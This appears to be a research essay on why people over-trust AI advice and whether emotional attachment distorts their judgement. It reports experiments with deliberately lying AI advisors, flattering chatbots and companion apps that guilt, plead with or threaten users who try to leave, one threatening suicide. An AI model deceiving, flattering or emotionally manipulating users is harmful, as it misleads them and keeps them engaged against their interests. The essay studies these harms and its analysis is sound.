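Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and gets 80 right. Two users each accept its advice 80 times. User A picks which answers to accept at random, while user B can usually spot a wrong one.

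| Out of 100 decisions | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Right advice rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 68 | 92 |

Both users are perfectly calibrated if judged by average reliance, but B makes 24 more correct decisions than A. A would do better by accepting everything, which would get 80 right.

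If the AI is right with probability p, and a user accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

reliance = pa + (1 − p)b

correct decisions = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The difference a − b measures how well the user tells good advice from bad. It is 0 for A and 0.75 for B. An experiment that reports only average reliance can't show this difference.

### Four experiments with a known track record

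In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) controlled exactly how accurate an AI assistant was. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls (it falls) when someone in a canoe drops a rock from the boat into the water. Each question had two options, and participants got about half of the questions right.

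Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for, and allowed it to lie. Over the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in some versions but not in others.

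The first three experiments used the language model GPT-4.5 and undergraduates at one American university (123, 128 and 420 people). The fourth used GPT-5 and 386 American adults recruited online, some of whom acted as advisors. The table shows how many people ended up choosing the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
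|---|---|---|---|
| 1: feedback, participants unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: no feedback, participants unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: feedback, participants sure and right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: no feedback, participants sure and right | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: feedback, AI advisor | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: feedback, human advisor | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how often people followed it. The gap between 38% and 48% in the third experiment could be chance, and in the second experiment all three assistants persuaded about nine people in ten. With feedback, people followed the assistant with the good record much more often.

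But the fifth question in the third experiment was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The 67% is therefore the share of people who gave up a correct answer when a previously reliable assistant argued against it. Among people who had received no feedback, the share was only 38%, although their assistant had been equally reliable. Feedback had taught people that the assistant was good, which made them more likely to accept its first mistake.

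It was reasonable to follow the assistant. By then, feedback had shown participants that it was right four times out of four, while two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one success and one failure, which gives the assistant a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 83%, chance of being right. A person whose own answers are no better than a coin toss should follow such an advisor when they disagree. Participants' trust was well calibrated to the assistant's general record but did not reflect its reliability on this occasion.

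Specialists can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

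### AI and human advisors

In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with human advisors 65% of the time. These figures cover all five questions, including those on which the advisor agreed with the participant from the start. When the advisor and participant initially disagreed on the first question, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with humans 50% of the time.

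So trust in the AI was high before it had any track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with a lot of trust in AI and lose it when they see errors, rather than building it up from experience. The evidence that a good record adds trust is weaker. One exploratory comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90%, but the planned test showed no reliable change.

The human advisors were other participants, who often knew little about the question and had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Their messages were a quarter as long as the AI's. So the result doesn't show that people would follow an AI over an expert such as a pharmacist.

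### When truth helped

If false claims were harder to defend than true ones, users would have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues found that the AI was more persuasive when arguing for the truth, but only with people who were already confident in their first answer. The difference was about 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident and close to zero for those who were 50% confident.

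This protection is weakest on subjects people know little about, which is where they are most likely to ask for help. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Arguing for the truth rather than a falsehood gave human advisors a larger advantage than it gave the AI. On the last question, human advisors persuaded 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for the AI. People may find it hard to argue for what they believe is false, which would make their lies easier to resist than an AI's.

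The researchers also used a language model to label the tactics in 3,563 conversations. When the AI's opening message flattered the participant, the odds that it would win were about 2.5 times as high. The researchers adjusted for what the participant wrote first, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed ready to agree. Flattery also wasn't necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5 was highly persuasive even though it flattered people in only 8% of conversations on comparable questions, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

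The advisor's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. People who rated themselves as experts in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others.

### Was the test too hard?

Earlier experiments had found that people could judge a human advisor's quality without feedback. In one of them, advisors estimated the dates of historical events. An advisor who dates the US Constitution to 1450 is obviously unreliable, but a wrong answer to a question with two options doesn't show how little the advisor knows.

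People can also use their own knowledge to judge an advisor. If most of what they firmly believe is true, then an advisor who keeps contradicting them is probably unreliable. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing questions so that participants were wrong about exactly half of the first four. In daily life, people's confident beliefs about their own job or street are presumably right more often than that. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, quiz takers followed Claude less often after it had argued against an answer they were sure of.

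Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also earned nothing for being right, which may have made them careless. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested whether money helps. Its 450 participants attempted puzzles designed to have a tempting wrong answer, and could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. About half the participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they were right.

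Among people who consulted the chatbot, payment and feedback together raised the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, and these people also followed right advice slightly more often (92.2% compared with 87.6%). In the terms of the two-user example, a − b rose from about 0.08 to 0.35, so people became better at telling good advice from bad, though they still followed more than half of the wrong advice.

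The chatbot's errors also still lowered accuracy. In the paid group, 64.2% answered correctly on one puzzle without the chatbot, compared with 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. In the unpaid group, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%. The drop was no smaller with payment and feedback, although these figures include people who never opened the chat. Because everyone in the paid group also got feedback, the experiment can't show what feedback did by itself.

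### Are people vigilant or trusting by default?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are harder to fool than is commonly thought. He says they compare a claim with what they already know, assess the arguments for it, and consider whether the source is competent and well-meaning. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued instead that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it and need further effort to reject it. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory similarly holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them suspicious.

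Jones and colleagues' results fit better with the idea that people trust a source by default. The AI influenced people before it had proved reliable, and a run of wrong answers didn't reduce its influence when people got no feedback.

People were more vigilant about individual claims. In the third experiment, a message that only stated the advisor's answer persuaded 17% of the participants who saw it on the last question, compared with 42% after a conversation. In early conversations without feedback, the AI won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, so people were evidently catching some of its errors.

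But participants who had resisted the assistant's false claims were as likely to follow it on the last question as those who had heard only true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Participants did express some suspicion when researchers asked directly. In the second experiment, they said that the accurate assistant had been wrong less often than the inaccurate one, yet they followed both about equally. Even with feedback, participants in the first experiment rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61% then took its advice.

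A defender of Mercier could reply that participants' trust was high because most had probably used chatbots that answer school physics correctly. Starting with trust would then be sensible, and keeping it would be understandable when nobody pointed out the errors. The experiments can't rule this out, because they did not measure participants' earlier experience with chatbots.

Mercier's view is harder to defend when people have to judge a source's motives. After seeing the assistant fail four times, people thought it was about as likely to have been instructed to mislead them as to have made honest errors. The researchers had in fact instructed it to argue for the wrong answers. Being vigilant about a source's intentions doesn't help people much if they can't tell deliberate deception from honest error.

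People checked claims when they had the knowledge to do so, but needed outside evidence before they lowered their trust in the source, so neither theory fully explains the results.

### Showing how sure the system is

A confidence display could help users before they get any feedback, if it showed them which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display with 72 physicians. Each physician assessed six written cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations, and the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test. For each case, this group also saw a score and a traffic light based on the average of ratings from three other language models.

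Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is one of the better results for any calibration aid, though the interval includes effects too small to matter much. Qazi and colleagues tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so either could have produced most of the improvement. The method also requires three extra models for every answer. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may be worse at spotting the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, because they may make the same ones.

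Older evidence is less encouraging. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2020 experiment in which showing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve their decisions. This can happen when people have no better answer of their own, since knowing that a model has a 40% chance of error doesn't tell them the right answer.

Warnings can also make people rely on an AI too little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images with an AI's help. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some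 groups, people became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) warns that some interventions push people from relying too much to relying too little.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it should let users check the answer for themselves. In another experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, explanations alone increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Overreliance was lower when answers came with sources or when people could see inconsistencies in wrong explanations.

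Some kinds of explanation help users judge when to trust an AI better than others. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from scans. Step-by-step explanations improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Errors may be easier to find in step-by-step reasoning than in a list.

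Both results concern people who could check the explanation against something. The man with the tablets could read a step-by-step account of how his drug works and still be unable to spot the false step. A link to the manufacturer's leaflet would help him more.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations, in which a user had replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. About 32% of the chatbots' answers invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a written web address. Phrases such as "studies show" normally signal that someone has looked at the evidence, but here they mostly came without any evidence for users to inspect.

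Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers in these exchanges. That is more scrutiny than the laboratory results might suggest, though a user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" is still relying on the source they are trying to check. Biswas and Lin's records also don't show whether users checked answers elsewhere. Expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking relative to disputing, but the study was observational and can't show that they caused it.

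### Making people think first

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested a more forceful approach called cognitive forcing. An interface might, for example, make people commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, or wait before the advice appears. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes these measures as having reduced overreliance. But they take effort, and participants in the 2021 experiment gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Companies that compete for users therefore have a reason to leave these measures out.

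More recent work also suggests that engagement matters. According to *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations alone don't reduce overreliance, but they can help when people have to engage with them, benefit from doing so, or find the explanation easier than the task.

Friction is a broader term for anything that slows a user down, such as a delay or an extra confirmation. Extra time by itself may do little. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it 72.3% of the time with a 30-second limit and 74.6% with no limit. The limit did hurt accuracy when people worked alone, so they could use extra time to think about a puzzle, but they didn't use it to question the chatbot. A delay seems more likely to help before the AI's answer than after it.

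### Training people about AI

Training is appealing because a person needs it only once. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases, while the rest got advice without errors.

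The errors lowered diagnostic scores by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on that half may have been about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read its advice could have been even larger.

Bad AI advice still misled physicians who had taken twenty hours of training, but untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial couldn't test this because every participant had taken the course. It also had no group without AI, so part of the gap between the two groups reflects help from the good advice rather than harm from the bad advice.

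The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had also had AI training, and they still benefited from the traffic light. A course can make people's average level of trust more accurate by teaching them that a system is sometimes wrong, but it can't teach them which particular answers will be wrong.

### Missing feedback or feeling?

Users might keep trusting an AI too much because they never learn which answers were wrong, or because their feelings about the AI distort how they treat the evidence they have. The first problem affects new and long-term users equally. The second should be stronger in people who are attached to the AI, and should persist even when they learn about its errors.

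The experiments demonstrate the first limit. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues randomly assigned whether people received feedback, and only those who received it followed the assistant according to its record. The experiments used short conversations about puzzles. The assistant had no voice or face, and people had no history with it and little reason to care about it.

They provide hardly any evidence for the second. The association with flattery hints at it but could have other explanations. In the first experiment, participants who learned that the assistant was always wrong also rated it less likeable. At least among strangers, then, liking did not keep people from using evidence of error.

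Third, people can rely too much on an AI even when they feel no attachment to it and get feedback on its performance. Many still followed an assistant that had failed four times out of four, and Shaw and Nave's participants accepted most of the wrong advice they saw. They may have lacked confidence in their own answers or been unwilling to make the effort to work one out.

The two limits could reinforce each other. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance from trust based on its purpose, which corresponds to whether a person seems to mean well. Someone with no record of a system's errors has little evidence of its performance, so they may give more weight to its apparent good intentions. A warm manner would then matter most where feedback is scarce. None of these experiments varied both feedback and warmth, so none tested this.

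The fifth premise is therefore right that users often can't correct overtrust by themselves. The premise's explanation is that their response to the system has already affected their judgement, but these experiments demonstrate a different reason. The man would be just as unable to tell whether the advice about his tablets was sound if the assistant were colder. He would need a pharmacist or some other independent check even if he had no feelings about the assistant.

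## When attachment distorts judgement

Researchers have documented that some people grieve when a company changes their AI companion, and that some keep going back to an app they had decided to leave. They have much less evidence that attachment makes people worse at judging whether a system is right, and the fifth premise depends on that claim.

Affective capture is a working term for attachment strong enough to change how a person weighs evidence about a system or acts on it. It isn't a diagnosis or an established concept in psychology. Suppose the man with the blood pressure tablets learns from his pharmacist that the assistant's advice was wrong. If he is attached but still judges the assistant fairly, he may feel let down, and he will trust it less about medicines. If his attachment amounts to capture, he will trust it as much as before, or accept that it was wrong but still follow its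 next advice about medicines.

Several more familiar states can look similar. Someone who likes a chatbot enjoys using it but may switch as soon as a better one comes out. A habit, such as opening the app on the bus, can form without any feeling. Dependence means struggling to function without the system, as an accountant might without a spreadsheet. Several of these studies use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's model of addiction, which has six components: the activity dominates a person's thoughts, changes their mood, takes up more and more time, causes distress when they stop, damages the rest of their life, and draws them back after they quit. None of these states requires a mistaken view of the system, and even a person addicted to a chatbot could know exactly how often it is wrong.

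People can also show signs of addiction with little evidence of a bond to the chatbot. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 posts by people who described themselves as hooked. One of the three types it identifies is an endless loop of questions and answers, which depends more on curiosity than affection. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), only about 7% of the posts involved sexual or romantic fulfilment.

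*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,207 interactions that users of seven Reddit communities described. Posts about AI coaches mentioned disruption to daily life most often (25%), while posts about AI romantic partners more often mentioned mood changes (38%) and strong attachment (15%). The last figure is hard to interpret because the researchers labelled escalating use "attachment".

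Three signs would suggest affective capture:

1. Evidence of error no longer lowers the person's trust.
2. The person knows the relevant facts about the system but doesn't act on them.
3. The person resists its correction or removal, even when shown a good reason for it.

### Three users who test the definition

A fond but critical user shows none of these signs. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026), a qualitative study, describes college students who confide in AI while recognising its limits as a partner. Someone like this might be miserable if the chatbot disappeared, but would still check what it told them about a drug.

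A user who knows what a companion costs and still pays is harder to classify. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. One of them, an autistic 20-year-old whose companion also presents itself as autistic, said it helped his mental health and was well worth $40. He knew the price and what he got for it, so this choice doesn't indicate capture. But he had also wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid, and couldn't stick to his decision because the characters looked so alive. That fits the second sign. Affective capture therefore describes how someone handles a particular decision, and the same person may handle the next one well.

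Defending a system against a documented fault can also be reasonable. Suppose the assistant has given the man 300 answers he knows were right, then one that was wrong. Laplace's rule of succession puts its chance of being right next time at 301/302 (99.7%) before the error and 301/303 (99.3%) after it, so his trust should hardly change. But if the error was about medicines, and only three of the correct answers were, the estimate for medicines falls from 4/5 (80%) to 4/6 (67%). He should therefore judge the advice about his tablets by the assistant's record on medicines, not by a year of good recipes.

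People who feel nothing for an AI assistant might also trust it too much. To show that attachment caused the excess trust, a researcher would have to compare an attached user with an unattached one who had seen the same record of the assistant's performance. If both lowered their trust by the same amount, attachment would not have distorted the first user's judgement, even if both still trusted the assistant too much.

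### Distorted beliefs in real conversations

The closest thing to direct evidence is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the University of Toronto. They didn't read users' chats themselves, but used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of "situational disempowerment". They use this term for cases where a person ends up with false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values.

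A transcript usually can't show whether this has happened, so most of the ratings concern the potential for it, such as when an AI confirms a user's suspicion that their relatives are spying on them. The researchers counted the harm as actual only when the conversation contained evidence of it, such as the user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

| Rating | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
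| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% |

These rates are low, with the most common severe problem found in about one conversation in 1,300. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would still mean tens of thousands of cases daily. The rates are much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

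Sharma and colleagues also rated each user's attachment, from none to severe. At the severe level, a user might say they no longer knew who they were without the AI. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common at higher levels of attachment. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority were more strongly associated with actual harm than the study's other two risk factors, dependence and vulnerability.

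Affective capture would produce this pattern, but so would other things. The same model rated attachment and distortion from the same transcript, so it may have rated dramatic conversations high on both. Attached users may also be more likely to come back and tell the AI what they did, which would make the harm easier to detect. And someone who already believed in a conspiracy might become attached to the AI because it was the only one that agreed. The ratings are also rough. Over 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

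The study found mixed evidence on whether users trust an AI less after seeing that it was wrong. In about 50 cases, users had adopted a distorted belief. Some ended relationships or lost money, and most still held the belief. However, they may never have seen evidence against it, because the AI had been confirming what they already suspected. In another group of about 50, users had sent AI-written messages to partners, relatives or former partners. Many regretted it at once, and some told the AI that they should have listened to their own intuition. These users had received feedback, often a row or a blocked number, which evidently made them reconsider.

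Users' ratings follow the same pattern. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when they seemed to have adopted a false belief, and less often when they had acted against their values. This fits the simpler explanation from the feedback experiments, that people don't object to errors they haven't noticed.

### Knowing the facts without acting on them

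Several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had feelings about their AI companions that didn't match what they knew about them. One man sent his companion photographs of his terrible staff meals, and it replied that it wished it could cook for him. He said he knew it was virtual, "but I still feel that she exists". A woman travelling alone got a restaurant recommendation from her companion, which claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the companion had made the story up, but the story still made her feel less lonely.

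Neither of them was misjudging anything. People cry at films they know are fiction, and a feeling that conflicts with the facts is a sign of capture only when the person acts on the feeling rather than the facts. The man who kept returning to Kindroid acted on his feeling. In the Claude conversations, too, some heavily dependent users said they meant to act independently and then came back for instructions on everyday decisions. These people failed to act on what they knew, but habit or anxiety could explain that as well as attachment could.

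One interview comes closer to showing how a bond might affect trust. A woman told her AI companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often, although she had learned only that it took her side.

*The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, a study of students who use AI for learning, describes this pattern more generally. Traditional theories hold that people become attached to those they already trust. With conversational AI, attachment may come first, because friendly exchanges begin long before the user has reason to assess the system's reliability. The attachment then makes the user more willing to accept its recommendations. If so, the man may trust his assistant's medical advice largely because he has spent a year of pleasant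 evenings with it.

### When the AI asks for care

Attachment theory mostly concerns people's need for comfort. De Freitas argues that AI companions also draw on a separate system, caregiving, which motivates people to protect someone who seems distressed or vulnerable. A companion can say it is lonely or afraid of being forgotten. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and abandons someone who appears to need them. De Freitas calls the combination caregiving-system capture, which is narrower than affective capture because it concerns only the user's wish to look after the AI.

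Feeling responsible for a chatbot could distort judgement in a way that ordinary attachment might not. Parents forgive a child's mistakes because it is a child, and users may likewise excuse the chatbot's errors or hesitate to report them. No study has tested whether users do this.

Chen and Hiniker's interviews contain many appeals for care from AI companions. One companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved it, however often she swore that she did. When a man complained that he was tired of studying, his companion asked, in effect, whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began to reassure it. When another woman tried to break up with a companion on Character.AI, it said it would kill itself. She was frightened, but she ended the relationship and has been wary of AI companions since. The researchers recruited some participants from online communities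 and also approached people who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews show that these things happen but not how often.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, measured how often apps try to stop people from leaving. They had GPT-4o play a user on six companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges. Two researchers then classified the apps' replies, 200 from each app.

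The share they judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading and pretending to hold the user back by force.

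In an experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and said goodbye. Jessie's reply was either neutral or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |
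| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Wanting to say one more thing | 98 | 3.6 |

All five messages kept people longer than the neutral goodbye, but the plea for care was the least effective. Participants also reported how they had felt. Curiosity explained the success of the "one more thing" message, anger explained some of the extra typing after the others, and guilt explained none of the effects.

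That counts against the caregiving account, at least among people who have just met the AI. In a later experiment, 1,137 people imagined receiving these messages from an app they used. The plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale, while the "one more thing" message made no reliable difference.

Of 50 people who replied to the plea, 54% were polite, and one kept reassuring Jessie after making it clear that they were leaving. Across the five manipulative messages, about three-quarters of those who continued the conversation also repeated that they wanted to go. So people can know that they want to leave and still stay for a minute or so out of politeness.

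De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after such a short acquaintance. The caregiving account predicts that the same plea would work better on people who have become attached through weeks of personal conversation. It also predicts that feeling responsible for an AI would lead some users to spend less time with other people, beyond any effect of the comfort they get from it. Neither prediction has been tested directly yet. One experiment found no difference between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but it used only the "one more thing" message, which doesn't appeal for care.

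### Mourning an update

The strongest evidence of attachment is what people said when companies changed their chatbots. Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it colder than the model it replaced. De Freitas and colleagues studied both events in a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each.

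*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the Replika change and from 20% to 33% after the ChatGPT change. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on Replika and 15% on ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, with terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

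The same paper reports how close users said they felt to their chatbot and to the people in their lives. Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship on their list, which included strangers if it was the same list Replika users were given. The ChatGPT posts therefore probably came from an unusually attached minority, and De Freitas told Boles that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users.

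Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than the loss of any other technology, but not to be noticeably more disappointed by it. This suggests they would feel more than annoyance at losing a useful product. However, mourning alone isn't evidence of distorted judgement, since people can grieve for a dog without overestimating its intelligence.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret users' grief and anger over Replika. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to a drug addict's withdrawal, while De Freitas treats them as a response to separation from a loved one. If users crave chatbots in general, another equally good chatbot should relieve their distress, but it should do little for users who miss a particular companion.

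### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The later history of GPT-4o provides a rough test. OpenAI withdrew the model when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers after an outcry. According to The Guardian, the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February, giving users about two weeks' notice. Users could recreate their companions' memories and quirks on other models, such as Claude, but they said nothing compared. *Abrupt Termination*, by a clinician writing as inbetweenminds, describes a woman in her thirties who couldn't eat or sleep because, in her words, "someone I love is being taken away".

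This looks more like a bond with a particular model than a craving for any chatbot. The protesters said that the newer models lacked emotion and understanding. If they were paying for a warm manner, the replacement was worse for them, and they had as much reason to complain as any customers whose product gets worse. Their protest may also look like the third sign, resisting removal, and the old model did have a fault to correct, since the new one was reportedly less sycophantic as well as colder.

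Their protest would be a sign of affective capture if they had defended GPT-4o despite seeing good evidence that it misled people like them. Posts and interviews don't establish that they did. The way companies handle these changes may also make the distress worse. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) notes that no platform has designed an ending for such relationships, although new rules on AI companions are likely to make endings more common.

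### The case for doubt

Some researchers doubt that users' bonds with AI count as attachment under a strict definition. *Human-AI attachment* describes scholars who want to apply the classic test, in which the AI must provide both comfort in distress and a secure base from which to explore the world. De Freitas, who thinks AI companions meet all four markers of attachment, concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. A companion that begs for reassurance would seem especially poorly suited to providing a secure base.

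Measures of dependence are also imprecise. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis and that researchers have adapted many of their criteria from work on gaming and social media. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. With a rate that high, the survey probably counted a good deal of ordinary use as dependence.

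Measures of attachment to AI are improving. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial from October 2026, describes a 15-item scale, developed with 1,259 people, that separates closeness to an AI, using it in place of human contact, and regarding it as deserving moral consideration. It also asks whether difficulty adapting to the loss of a particular AI reflects anything beyond the strength of the bond, general dependence on AI, and understandable grief. None of this measures how accurately people judge what the AI tells them.

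Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 publications and found that researchers use the terms trust, attachment and dependence for different processes. Only 22 were original empirical studies, and Yan rated the evidence from 16 of these as weaker and from six as moderate.

Selection is a more serious problem. If lonely or distressed people are more likely to seek out AI companions, as some evidence suggests, attached users may have worse lives, and perhaps worse judgement, for reasons unrelated to AI. DIGIT reports a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a similar link with fear of rejection. Ciriello,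 Gal and Turel (2026), who surveyed 277 companion users, treat loneliness as a cause of intimacy with AI, but acknowledge that a survey taken at one time can't establish the direction of causation.

Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026) describes research using quasi-experiments, which compare groups without randomly assigning people to them. Researchers can match the groups on what they know about each person, but they may not know, for example, that someone downloaded a companion app the week after a divorce.

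Kirk and colleagues randomly chose who got a warm model in their month-long trial, so selection can't explain why those people were sadder when the week's conversations ended. But the difference was only 6 points out of 100, and the trial didn't test whether sadder people were any worse at spotting wrong answers.

### Attachment and calibration in the same people

No published study appears to have measured both how attached people are to an AI and how well their trust matches its accuracy. The argument for affective capture needs this evidence. Sharma and colleagues come closest, but they looked for distorted beliefs in single conversations and did not measure how users' trust changed when the AI was right or wrong. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted their chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but did not check whether that trust was warranted. Jones and colleagues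 controlled the assistant's accuracy exactly, but their participants had only just started using it.

Researchers could combine the last two approaches. They would randomly assign people to a warm or a cold model for a month or more and measure their attachment. Participants would then ask their model a series of questions with checkable answers. Both groups would receive identically worded answers, half of them wrong, and participants would learn after each answer whether it was right.

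Suppose both groups start by accepting 80% of the answers, and after ten questions users of the cold model accept 55% and users of the warm model accept 75%. Both groups saw the same evidence, so the 20-point gap would be the effect of a month of warmth on how people respond to error. If attachment caused the gap, it should be widest among the most attached users. If both groups fell to 55%, the warm model's users might still be heartbroken to lose it, but they would be judging its answers no worse than the cold model's users.

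## Oversight by people who are attached to the system

If a month of warmth does make people slower to react to errors, the harm depends on what they are deciding. The man with the blood pressure tablets decides only for himself. But raters, reviewers, the public and regulators all help oversee AI systems. Developers use raters' approval in training, organisations appoint reviewers to check a system's output, and the public and regulators decide what companies may sell. These four groups judge different things, and attachment can affect some of their judgements more easily than others.

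### Users

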